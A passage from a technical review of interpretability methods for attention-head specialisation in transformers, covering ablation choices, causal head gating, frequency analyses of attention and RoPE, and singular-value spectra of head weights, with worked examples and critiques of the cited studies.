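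The advantage over the simpler method, the Logit Lens, was less consistent in reducing toxic language. Flipping 32 heads cut the number of toxic responses to 66% of the original on one set of prompts and 49% on another. The figures were 71% and 68% for heads chosen with the Logit Lens, and 113% and 95% for random heads. With only eight heads, the Logit Lens did slightly better on the second set.

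The method also worked on image captions from LLaVA, a model that processes both pictures and text. Flipping 16 heads removed almost all colour words, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by 5 increased the number of colour words by more than 60%. Unlike a pattern score, these results show that the selected heads can influence a concept with limited damage elsewhere.

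These results don't show how much the heads contribute in normal use, because reversing the sign of a head's output changes it twice as much as deleting it does. The ranking also favours heads whose outputs resemble words, so it may miss an essential head that passes a word's position to a later head. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete or noisy word list can also bias the selection.

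### How much the loss depends on a head's weights

Both of these methods require the researcher to guess a role or a concept first. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, start without a guess. They slightly disturb a head's weights and measure how much the loss rises. If the weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss, the head needs little information to do its work. If most changes do damage, its weights hold a lot of detail. The estimate is

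$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

where $w^*$ stands for the trained weights, $w$ for a disturbed version, $\ell_n$ for the loss on $n$ text samples and $n\beta$ for a constant, which the researchers set to 30. An average rise of 0.1 nats therefore gives a coefficient of 3. The disturbances combine random noise with a pull towards lower loss and another pull back to the trained weights. "Refined" means that the researcher disturbs only one part of the model, measures the loss on a particular kind of text, or does both.

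They applied this to a model of about 3 million parameters, with two layers of eight attention heads and no multilayer perceptrons. Heads with the same role had similar curves over training. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, tended to finish with low coefficients, and heads that had memorised many fixed phrases finished with high ones.

The model had two induction heads with nearly identical final coefficients on general text, but on computer code one had a much higher coefficient than the other. Ablating each head showed that the one with the higher coefficient mattered more for predicting repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. The two heads had the same role by the usual definition but did partly different work, and a score based on attention patterns would have missed this difference.

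The coefficient measures how much a head has learned but not what it has learned, so two heads with equal values may do the same job or different ones. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone, so the method needs saved copies of the model from throughout training. They also trust the order of the heads more than the values themselves, partly because the theory assumes that training has reached a local minimum of the loss. Comparing architectures is harder still, because a redesigned head's value may differ only because the head has more or fewer weights to disturb.

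### What replaces the head during ablation

Ablation directly measures a head's effect on a specific function, but the result depends on what replaces the head's output. Besides zero and the head's average output, researchers often use its output on another, randomly chosen input, which is called resampling.

An invented example shows how these choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose each head writes a single number, and the damage is the squared distance between that number and its replacement. Head A's output averages about 3 with a variance of 1, and head B's averages 0 with a variance of 4.

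| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A (mean 3, variance 1) | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Head B (mean 0, variance 4) | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Zero ablation makes head A look more important because it removes the constant 3, which later layers have adapted to. The other two methods keep that constant on average and measure only the part that depends on the input, so they rank head B first.

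In this example, resampling always causes twice the damage of mean ablation, so both methods rank the heads in the same order. In a real network, the rankings can differ. If a head writes either +1 or −1, its average may be close to 0, a value that later layers never normally receive. Those layers might treat it as "no information", which would make the model's output less certain. Resampling gives them a value they normally receive but that is often wrong, which can lead the model to produce a wrong output with high confidence.

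Wang and colleagues compared all three ablation methods on their two-layer model. The curves over training had mostly the same shape, with one clear exception, a head whose curve peaked only under zero ablation. Resampling separated the types of head best and ranked them in nearly the same order as the learning coefficient. The practical differences were small, so the researchers used mean ablation for the rest of their work.

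That is reassuring, but only for one small, ordinary transformer. An architecture that encourages its heads to write a large constant could still look much more dependent on those heads under zero ablation. Comparisons between architectures are therefore safer if the new design comes out ahead under more than one replacement for a head's output.

### Heads with several jobs

To find out what each head did, Wang and colleagues ablated it and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most across 100,000 samples of training text. A program then sorted these predictions into four patterns: repeated sequences, matching pairs such as brackets, phrases with a gap in the middle, and fixed phrases.

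One second-layer head came close to the ideal of a single role, since 98% of its predictions involved matching pairs, mostly brackets and quotation marks. In another second-layer head, 43% of predictions involved matching pairs, such as "neither … nor" and questions that needed a question mark, and 33% involved phrases with a gap, including the full stops in abbreviations like "N.A.S.A.".

The disentanglement formula can turn these percentages into scores. If each head's remaining predictions all belong to one other pattern, the first head scores 0.93 and the second 0.23, equivalent to 1.1 and 2.9 patterns. The percentages count predictions but don't measure how much worse each one became. The scores also depend on the set of categories used.

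In the same model, the head for brackets could close a simple pair largely on its own by the end of training, but for nested brackets it relied on information from several heads in the first layer. This evidence comes from path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the model alone. A table with a single column for "brackets" would combine the two cases and make the function look more concentrated in one head than it is.

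If a head does several jobs, researchers can try to split it into smaller units. The matching-pursuit procedure already expresses a head's output as a sum of token directions, so researchers could remove one direction at a time and fill in a table row for each. They could also use directions learned by sparse autoencoders, which Mueller and colleagues used on whole activations. Splitting heads may be the best way to study an ordinary transformer. But if a new architecture is claimed to have one job per head, needing to split its heads to find those jobs is evidence against the claim.

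### Removing heads together

Ablating heads individually misses functions that depend on combinations of heads. Pairwise ablation compares the damage from removing two heads with the sum of their separate effects. If removing either head lowers the score by 0.1 points but removing both lowers it by 1.0, the extra 0.8 suggests that each can compensate for the loss of the other. If removing either head or both lowers the score by 1.0 points, the two probably work in sequence. An induction head and the earlier head that supplies it with information about previous tokens could produce this result.

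A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads, and a function may depend on larger groups. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing every combination by giving each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts all the gates together to make the correct text for a task as likely as possible.

A gate close to 1 is ambiguous at this point, because the head may be useful or may simply make no difference. The researchers therefore continue the fit twice from the same starting point. In one version they add a slight push that opens gates, and in the other a slight push that closes them. The push is weak enough that it should only move heads that matter little to the task. These invented values show how they read the results:

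| Gate when pushed open | Gate when pushed closed | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Facilitating: the model needs the head |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Irrelevant: the gate follows the push |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | Interfering: the task goes better without the head |

They tried this on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about syntax, common sense and mathematics. Switching individual heads on and off had the effects expected from their labels. For mathematics, 53% of heads were facilitating, compared with 26% for syntax and 27% for common sense.

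The labels were unstable. The researchers repeated every fit with ten seeds, which changed only the fitting of the gates, not the language model. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Heads facilitating in all ten fits | Heads facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

If the same 26% of heads were necessary for syntax every time, both columns would show 26%. If each fit picked 26% of the heads at random, about 95% would appear at least once in ten fits and almost none would appear every time. The observed syntax figures are closer to the random case. Each selection of heads was good enough for the task, so Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many alternative groups of heads that can do the same job, and that a head's role depends on which others are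 active. Some of the variation may also come from imperfect fitting.

A list of important heads from a single fit is therefore weak evidence that heads do different work. The instability could still help compare architectures. If a new design gives each function its own few heads, repeated fits should select the same heads, and the values in the two columns should be much closer than they are for Llama.

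The gates were also checked against patching. Heads that patching had identified as important for simple word tasks and abstract patterns had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. Each head's score was its highest over 10 or 20 fits, which makes high scores easier to reach, but the same method was used for both groups.

### Changing one function and keeping the others

A causal effect on one function shows separation only if the other functions stay intact. The RAVEL benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this using things with several known attributes, such as cities, which have a country, a language and a continent. The experimenter copies part of the model's activation for one city into a run about another. The cause score measures how often the targeted answer changes to match the first city, and the isolation score measures how often the answers about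 other attributes stay the same.

For example, copying one head's output from a prompt about Paris into a prompt about Tokyo might change the model's answer about the country from Japan to France. If its answer about the local language is still Japanese, the head's output has changed the country without changing the language.

Both scores are necessary because a high score on either one alone is easy to get. Copying the model's entire state would give a perfect cause score and an isolation score of zero, and changing nothing would do the reverse. Both cases average 0.5, so an average slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence of separation.

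Nam and colleagues ran a similar test with their gates on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used six word tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, and presented each in two ways. One prompt gave ten examples without stating the task, while the other described the task and gave one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks so that the model would fail with one kind of prompt and succeed with the other, then tested them on the sixth.

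Suppressing the ability to follow instructions cut accuracy on plurals from 98% to 0% when the model was given the instruction, but only from 98% to 92% when it was given the ten examples. This separation is close to ideal, and it held for a task that the gates had never been fitted to. Suppressing the ability to learn from examples separated the two abilities less cleanly. Accuracy with the examples fell from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with the instruction also fell, to 21%.

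When the researchers suppressed instructions, the ability they did not suppress remained robust in four of the six tasks, compared with three when they suppressed examples. It remained robust in both cases for only two tasks, translating English into French and changing verbs from the present to the past tense. The heads for understanding a task and the heads for carrying it out therefore seem to overlap to a degree that varies by task.

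## How is a head's frequency specialisation measured?

Some architectures are meant to separate heads by scale, so that one head handles short patterns in the text and another handles long ones. Researchers often describe this as a difference in frequency, but they use the word for two measurements. One measures how a head's attention weights rise and fall along the text. The other measures which rotation speeds the head relies on, in transformers that represent position by rotating queries and keys. A head can look specialised on one measurement but not on the other.

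### The spectrum of one row of attention

The discrete Fourier transform breaks a row of numbers into waves. Take the weights $a_0,\dots,a_7$ that a head gives to eight tokens. For a wave that completes $k$ cycles over the row, the power is

$$P_k = \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{7} a_t\cos\tfrac{2\pi kt}{8}\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{7} a_t\sin\tfrac{2\pi kt}{8}\Big)^2$$

The values for $k=5$, 6 and 7 repeat those for 3, 2 and 1, so five numbers describe the row.

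| Attention weights | $P_0$ | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ | $P_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One eighth on each token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One half on each of two adjacent tokens | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |

If all the weight is on a single token, each sum has only one term, and the squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1, so the power is 1 on every wave. Equal weights on all tokens cancel on every wave except the flat one at $k=0$. If the weight is split equally between two adjacent tokens, the fastest wave changes sign between them, so their contributions cancel. If those are the first two tokens, the cosine and sine sums at $k=2$ are both one half, which gives a power of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

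The power spectrum doesn't depend on where in the row the weight is. Moving the weight along the row changes how the power is split between the cosine and sine sums, but not the total power. A head that attends only to the previous token therefore has the same flat spectrum as one that attends only to the first token of a document.

A head can also have high-frequency power when it attends to distant tokens. If a head puts half its weight on the first token and half on the fifth, its powers from lowest to highest frequency are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. This head has more power at the highest frequency than the head that attends to two neighbouring tokens.

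### Five measures and a claim about bands

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *Beyond Position*, used spectra like these to compare the heads of trained language models. Three of their measures come directly from the power values. For a frequency band $b$, they are

$$\beta(b) = \frac{\sum_{k\in b}P_k}{\sum_k P_k}, \qquad S = \frac{\max_k P_k}{\sum_k P_k - \max_k P_k}, \qquad H_s = -\sum_k \hat P_k \ln \hat P_k$$

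where $\hat P_k$ is the power at $k$ divided by the total. The band share $\beta$ is the fraction of power in a band. The low band covers the bottom quarter of the frequency range, the middle band the next half and the high band the top quarter. Frequency selectivity $S$ compares the largest power with the sum of all the others. Spectral entropy $H_s$ is high if the power is spread over many frequencies.

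Here are the three invented rows again, counting $k=0$ and 1 as low, 2 and 3 as middle, and 4 as high.

| Attention weights | Low, middle, high | Selectivity | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Two adjacent tokens | 74%, 26%, 0% | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| Equal on all eight | 100%, 0%, 0% | infinite | 0 |

The name "selectivity" is misleading. Attention weights are never negative and sum to one, so the power at frequency zero is always 1 and no other frequency can exceed it. A high selectivity therefore means that the head spreads its attention smoothly over many tokens, and doesn't show that it is tuned to a particular rhythm. The value also depends on row length. A head that attends only to one token scores 0.25 in a row of 8 and 0.004 in a row of 512.

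Ruscio and colleagues also fade each row to zero at both ends (a Hann window) and pad it with zeros before the transform. Both steps are standard in signal processing, but the fading reduces the influence of the first and most recent tokens.

Wavelet entropy and scale sensitivity, two more of their measures, use wavelets, which are short waves that each cover one stretch of the row. A wavelet coefficient $W(s,\tau)$ measures how well the weights match a wavelet of width $s$ at location $\tau$, so the coefficients keep the information about location that the power spectrum loses. Wavelet entropy adds them up for each width:

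$$H_w(s) = -\sum_\tau |W(s,\tau)|^2 \ln |W(s,\tau)|^2$$

The entropy is meant to show how widely the head's activity at a given width is spread, but it also depends on the amount of activity because the formula doesn't divide the squared coefficients by their total. For example, a single coefficient of 0.5 has no spread but gives an entropy of 0.35. The sum also discards location, because it doesn't depend on which $\tau$ each coefficient came from.

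Scale sensitivity measures how much the wavelet coefficients change when the text is shortened to a half or a quarter of its tokens. The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the coefficients before and after shortening, so 0 means that the pattern kept its shape.

Ruscio and colleagues ran these measures on 500 Wikipedia sequences with models from the Llama, Gemma, Pythia, Mistral and Qwen families. They conclude that heads specialise in different frequency bands and together resemble a wavelet decomposition. They report that the low band holds 60–80% of the power, the middle band 15–25% and the high band 5–15%. Average selectivity ranged from 0.17 in Pythia 2.8B to 0.80 in Mistral 7B, and average spectral entropy from 2.24 in Gemma 2 2B to 3.79 in Pythia 2.8B. Halving the text gave low scale sensitivity in all of these models, between 0.03 and 0.08.

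The band shares only weakly support a division of labour between heads. If heads divided the bands between them, some would have most of their power in the high band. Ruscio and colleagues describe high-frequency heads as having 5–15% of their power there, which is less than the 25% that any head reading a single token would have in a long row. The spread between heads is better evidence. In Mistral 7B, selectivity had a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so the heads did differ, although the measurement itself might account for some of that. The researchers ablated no heads or bands, so they found differences only in attention patterns.

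### Which rotations a head uses

Most current language models represent position with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits a head's query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every pair has its own speed, $\omega_r = 10{,}000^{-2r/d}$ radians per token in the standard version, where $r$ counts the pairs from zero. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then

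$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{r} |q_r||k_r|\cos\big((i-j)\,\omega_r + \varphi_r\big)$$

where $|q_r|$ and $|k_r|$ are the lengths of the two arrows and $\varphi_r$ is the angle between them before rotation. Only the distance $i-j$ matters, not the absolute positions.

The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle in about 6 tokens. If its arrows line up at distance zero, the cosine falls to 0.54 at one token and to −0.42 at two. The slowest pair turns by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so its cosine is still 0.995 after 1,000 tokens. A head can therefore use fast pairs to pick out a particular distance and slow pairs to match content at almost any distance.

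This measurement can distinguish heads that have the same Fourier spectrum. For example, a head that always reads the previous token and a head that finds the earlier mention of a name, wherever it is, both put their weight on a single token, so both have a flat spectrum. But the previous-token head needs fast rotations, while the name-finding head can rely on slow ones.

The simplest way to measure how much a head uses each frequency is to compare the lengths of the arrows, since a pair with short arrows can't add much to the score. Barbero and colleagues analysed Gemma 7B in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) and found that it mostly uses the low frequencies. *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* notes that earlier studies disagree about what the high and low frequencies do, and proposes another measure of how much a model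 uses each one.

Other papers study waves that don't run along the text. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a small transformer that does modular addition, in which each head's attention closely follows a wave of one frequency over the values of the numbers, rather than their positions. In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022), the spectrum describes how a whole attention map changes a signal passing through it. Evidence that a head has "frequency specialisation" in one of these senses is not evidence that it has it in another.

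### Position or content

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, rearrange a head's input to link rotation speeds to what the head does. A head acts positionally if its scores stay at the same positions when the tokens move. It acts symbolically if the scores move with the tokens. The researchers prove that a head can do both on the same input only if it attends to all the earlier tokens equally.

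Real heads are rarely purely positional or purely symbolic, so each head gets a graded score for both. The method divides the input into blocks, averages the head's attention weights within each block, and swaps two blocks. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the pair of averages before the swap and the pair after it. The symbolic score makes the same comparison, but with the earlier pair in reverse order. If the averages were 0.06 and 0.01 before the swap, a purely positional head would keep them in that order, while a purely symbolic head would reverse them.

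| Averages after the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06, 0.01 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.01, 0.06 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.03, 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Even the purely positional head in the top row scores 0.32 for symbolic behaviour, because averages of attention weights can't be negative. So the two scores are only meaningful together.

Gemma-2-2b-it was tested on 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one of the people. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic. Each rotary pair was then scored as if it were a small head of its own. Slowly rotating pairs were mostly symbolic and moderately fast ones positional. Some of the fastest pairs scored high on both, which by the theorem means nearly uniform attention. The other models tested, from the Qwen and Llama families, gave similar results.

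The scores also depended on where the answer was in the list. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the question was about the first statement, and the balance gradually reversed as the answer moved towards the end. A head's score is therefore not a fixed property of the head, and a comparison of two architectures should use the same prompts for both.

To test whether rotary speed affects performance, Urrutia and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with one head and a single rotary speed. The model could learn to return the symbol at a given position only with relatively fast rotations, and to find the entry for a given symbol only with slow ones. A third task, finding the last of several entries for a symbol, requires both positional and symbolic information. No single speed was enough for this task, but a head with one unrotated pair and one suitably rotated pair could solve it. One head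 can therefore need two frequencies for one function, so an architecture that confines every head to a narrow band could make such a function harder to learn or spread it over several heads.

Standard architectures can also develop strong positional specialisation during ordinary training. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) found that, on tasks that closely tie content to position, small RoPE models concentrated nearly all the positional processing of their early layers in a single head. A new architecture has to separate functions better than these models do to count as an improvement.

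### Designs that give heads their own frequencies

Standard RoPE gives every head the same set of rotation speeds. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let each head learn its own speeds, along with a factor that sharpens its attention as the text gets longer. They trained four models on 100 billion tokens of web text and compared them with standard RoPE and with partial RoPE, which leaves some pairs of dimensions unrotated. The table shows the training loss over the last 200 steps.

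| Model | RoPE | Partial RoPE | AdaRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-type, 430M parameters | 2.692 | 2.686 | 2.663 |
| Qwen3-type, 430M | 2.671 | 2.659 | 2.656 |
| Llama-type, 1.3B | 2.452 | 2.444 | 2.442 |
| OLMoE, 2.7B | 2.725 | 2.718 | 2.717 |

AdaRoPE had the lowest loss in all four models, averaging 0.016 nats less than RoPE. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks was also 0.91 percentage points higher than RoPE's. But in three of the four models, partial RoPE, which doesn't give heads different rotation speeds, achieved at least 80% of the reduction in loss.

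In a more direct test of the individual speeds, making all heads in the smaller Llama-type model share one learned set of speeds raised the loss from 2.663 to 2.685. Removing the sharpening factor while letting the heads keep their own speeds raised it almost as much, to 2.683. Most of the gain over RoPE therefore depended on having both individual speeds and the sharpening factor.

The benefit was much larger on long texts. Adjusting only the speeds and sharpening factors, using 100 training samples, extended Llama-3-8B's context window from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The extended model scored 51.9 on a long-text benchmark at 64,000 tokens, compared with 12.8 for YaRN, a common method that rescales the speeds equally for every head.

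None of these results shows that the heads' functions became more separate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that AdaRoPE heads use their pairs more evenly than RoPE heads. This could be because a head can change unsuitable speeds to useful ones instead of leaving those pairs unused. The head would then score as less specialised on a measure that only counts the pairs it uses, even if its speeds had become more alike. Comparisons should therefore use the actual speeds rather than the numbering of the pairs.

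*Robust Filter Attention* (Racioppo, 2026) assigns the frequencies instead of letting heads learn them. The method treats every token as a noisy observation of a hidden state and gives more weight to observations it predicts are reliable. In the spectrally coupled version, each head gets its own band of rotation speeds, and its signal fades at a rate proportional to the fastest speed in that band, $\mu_h = b\,\omega_{h,\max}$, so fast heads lose distant information sooner than slow ones. After one full rotation at the band's fastest speed, a fraction $e^{-2\pi b}$ of the signal remains, or 73% for $b=0.05$.

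Racioppo trained small models with six layers of eight heads on 512-token passages from Wikipedia articles, then tested them on longer passages. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better. The coupled version uses $b=0.05$.

| Method | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 27.93 | 202.36 |
| RoPE with separate bands and fading | 28.02 | 87.44 |
| Robust Filter Attention without separate bands | 28.01 | 38.46 |
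| Spectrally coupled version | 27.54 | 37.19 |
| ALiBi (a penalty that grows with distance) | 28.59 | 26.30 |

Separate bands and fading didn't help ordinary RoPE at the training length. Within Robust Filter Attention, they lowered perplexity from 28.01 to 27.54, a difference in loss of 0.017 nats. At 4,096 tokens, most of the improvement over RoPE came from the rest of the method, and ALiBi, which doesn't use rotations, did even better. On a second dataset, BabyLM, the coupled version's perplexity at the training length was only slightly lower than RoPE's, at 17.36 compared with 17.46.

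The designer assigned these heads separate bands, so finding those bands in the trained model would only confirm that the code works. Racioppo also observes that the heads with fading attend at different characteristic distances, which is a real difference in their attention patterns. But the assigned bands don't determine whether the model uses one head for agreement and another for copying names. *FourierQK* (2026) instead applies a Fourier transform across the whole sequence.

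### Filtering one band out of one head

A causal test would remove one band from one head and measure which functions suffer. It could work like this:

1. Choose a head and a band of rotation periods, such as 6 to 50 tokens.
2. Subtract the contribution of the pairs in that band from the head's attention scores, before softmax.
3. Run the rest of the model normally and measure the change in every function on the list.
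4. Repeat this for other bands and heads, and for random sets containing the same number of pairs.

Each pair of head and band then has its own row in the table of functions, and the disentanglement and completeness formulas apply as before.

Subtracting before softmax ensures that the result is still a valid attention pattern. Filtering the weights directly can produce negative weights, which no attention head can produce. For example, if a row has all its weight on the first of eight tokens, removing the fastest wave leaves 0.875, 0.125, −0.125, 0.125 and so on. In many current models, several heads share the same keys, and deleting part of a key would affect all of them, so the filter has to act on one head's query or scores.

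*Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Shi, Yin and Li, 2026) describes the nearest published method. It subtracts one rotary pair from one head's scores and measures how far the attention pattern moves, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the weights on two tokens change from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.50 each, the score is 0.13. A companion test keeps the pair but stops its rotation, which removes the position information and leaves the content match intact. In Qwen3-4B, heads that retrieve information from far back relied mostly on slow pairs, and stopping the rotation of those pairs generally had much less effect than removing them. Heads that were more positional relied on faster pairs and needed the rotation. Many heads showed both patterns. These tests act on a single head and frequency, but they measure changes in attention, not in function.

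Shi and colleagues also measured performance after stopping the rotation of two adjacent pairs throughout a 380-million-parameter model. The pairs had periods of about 2,650 and 3,530 tokens, slightly longer than the training passages. Average accuracy fell from 27.7% to 21.6% on retrieval tasks, and from 17.6% to 2.2% on one task with long documents. Accuracy on common-sense questions hardly changed (42.66% to 42.63%). This shows that a band can matter for one function and not another, but it doesn't show which heads were responsible.

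In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) filtered a band out of a selected group of heads and tested whether the model could still find a random passphrase hidden in a long passage from a book. Setting the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 numbers to zero in the retrieval heads cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.18, whereas zeroing 32 random numbers left it at 0.98. Removing the slow numbers from other heads in the same layers had no effect. The effect had the same direction in all five models tested this way, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The experiment builds on Chiang and Yogatama (2025), who found that masking slow rotations in retrieval heads damaged long-text question answering and that masking fast ones did not. The controls make Bayram's result the strongest evidence that a band matters in particular heads, but the experiment changed many heads at once.

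*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports an intervention on a single head in Pythia-410m that attends to the previous token and passes the information to induction heads. Removing the part of the head's computation that depends on the direction of rotation flattened its preference for the previous token and raised the loss on repeated sequences fourfold. This links the head to one function, but the intervention covered all its frequencies at once.

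The type of intervention can change which band appears important. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) shifts the positions that a band represents rather than deleting it. On two tasks, shifting the fast band by 128 tokens changed the model's preference for an answer by an average of 0.17 and 0.18 logits, while the same shift in the slow band changed it by 0.001 and 0.002. Slow pairs barely turn over 128 tokens, so this small effect doesn't contradict Bayram's finding that deleting them destroys retrieval. Shifting a band tests only whether the model needs the band's positional information, while deleting it also removes its contribution to matching content.

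Nobody appears to have run the full test on a language model, which would remove one band from one head at a time and measure the effect on a list of functions. The computation should be manageable, since a model with 1,024 heads and four bands has 4,096 combinations, far fewer than pairwise ablation would need. Comparing architectures would need more care, because in a design like Racioppo's a head may have only one band. Removing that band disables all of the head's rotary matching, while removing the same band from an ordinary head leaves most of it working. A larger effect in the new model would then be partly due to the larger intervention.

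## What do the singular values of a head's weights reveal?

Researchers also use the word "spectral" for measurements based on the spectrum of a weight matrix, which is its list of singular values. These values show how strongly the matrix responds to different directions of input, and are unrelated to waves along the text. Computing them requires no text, so comparing the heads of two architectures this way takes little compute. A head with only a few large singular values has not necessarily specialised.

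### A matrix as a sum of directions

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes both its length and its direction. Singular value decomposition breaks the change into simple pieces by expressing the matrix as a sum:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term measures how much of the direction $v_k$ the input contains, multiplies that amount by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and produces an output in the direction $u_k$. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For example,

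$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 3\,u_1v_1^\top + 1\,u_2v_2^\top, \qquad u_1=v_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad u_2=v_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix triples a vector that points along (1, 1) and leaves one that points along (1, −1) unchanged. The vector (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), so it becomes (3, 3) + (1, −1) = (4, 2). The input and output directions are the same here because the matrix is symmetric, but in a trained head they usually differ.

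### The products that a head uses

A head has four weight matrices, but its behaviour depends on only two products of them. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$, the score between the current token $x_i$ and an earlier token $x_j$ is

$$q_i\cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j$$

so the query and key matrices affect the score only through $W_Q^\top W_K$. What the head copies from token $j$ is $W_O W_V x_j$, which depends only on the product of the value and output matrices. In GPT-2 Small, each product has 768 rows and 768 columns but at most 64 non-zero singular values, because the head works with only 64 dimensions.

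The singular values of $W_Q$ alone are not a property of what the head does. Take any invertible matrix $A$, and replace $W_Q$ with $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(A^{-1})^\top W_K$. The new product is

$$(AW_Q)^\top (A^{-1})^\top W_K = W_Q^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

and every attention score stays the same. Suppose that the product is the two-by-two matrix above. If $W_Q$ holds the whole matrix and $W_K$ is the identity, $W_Q$ has singular values 3 and 1. If $W_Q$ is the identity and $W_K$ holds the matrix, $W_Q$ has singular values 1 and 1. A metric that used $W_Q$ alone would report a difference between two heads that behave identically. The value and output matrices have the same freedom.

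Rotating the whole residual stream, which also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, rotates the products' singular vectors but doesn't change their singular values. Many models multiply the stream by learned scales before a head reads it, so a fair comparison includes those scales in the products. In models with rotary position embedding, a rotation sits between the two matrices, so $W_Q^\top W_K$ gives the scores only at distance zero. Using $W_Q$ alone doesn't solve this, because multiplying a rotary pair by 10 in the queries and dividing it by 10 in the keys changes the singular values of $W_Q$ but not the scores.

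### Effective rank and the random baseline

Effective rank summarises a spectrum as an equivalent number of equally strong directions. It uses the same arithmetic as the equivalent number of functions per head:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

For singular values of 3 and 1, the squares are 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.38. Computing the shares without squaring would give 1.75. A related measure, the participation ratio, is $1/\sum_k p_k^2$, which gives 1.22. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses the name "participation ratio" for the entropy formula, so it helps to check which formula produced a reported value.

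A random matrix doesn't have equal singular values either. If the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are independent draws from a bell curve, the participation ratio of their product is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+2n/D}$$

for a head with $n$ dimensions in a stream of width $D$. With GPT-2 Small's 64 and 768, this is about 55. A trained head with a participation ratio of 50 therefore uses only slightly fewer directions than an untrained one, although 50 out of 64 might look like a sign of learning.

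The random baseline also depends on how the model is divided into heads, so each architecture needs its own. If a developer replaced the 12 heads of 64 dimensions with 6 heads of 128, the baseline would fall from 86% of the maximum to 75% (96 out of 128), and the new heads would look more concentrated even before training.

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post marked as work in progress, compares trained heads with simulated random ones. Most heads in GPT-2 had participation ratios near the random value, and the clearest exceptions were in the earliest layers. Larger models had more concentrated query-key spectra, most clearly in the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Matrix shape can't explain this trend, because the random baseline moves the other way, from about 80% of the maximum participation ratio in the smallest Pythia model to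 about 95% in the largest. According to the post, larger models may have more specialised heads, but the decomposition alone can't show what the unusual early heads do.

A head whose singular values are close to those of a random matrix may still have learned something, because training can turn the singular vectors towards useful directions while barely changing the singular values.

### Few directions can serve many functions

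A low effective rank means that a few directions account for most of the strength of a head's weights, but the head may still serve more than one function. For example, a head's query-key matrix could have a single non-zero singular value and make the head attend to names. Later layers could then use the head's output both to repeat a name and to link a pronoun to one. The matrix's effective rank would be 1, the lowest possible value, but if ablating the head harmed both functions equally, its disentanglement score on them would be 0.

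A head with a single function can also have a high effective rank. A head that copies whatever token it attends to has to keep thousands of tokens distinguishable, so its value-output matrix needs many directions of similar strength. An architecture that forced every head's effective rank down could damage this copying head while improving its specialisation score.

### When singular vectors match features

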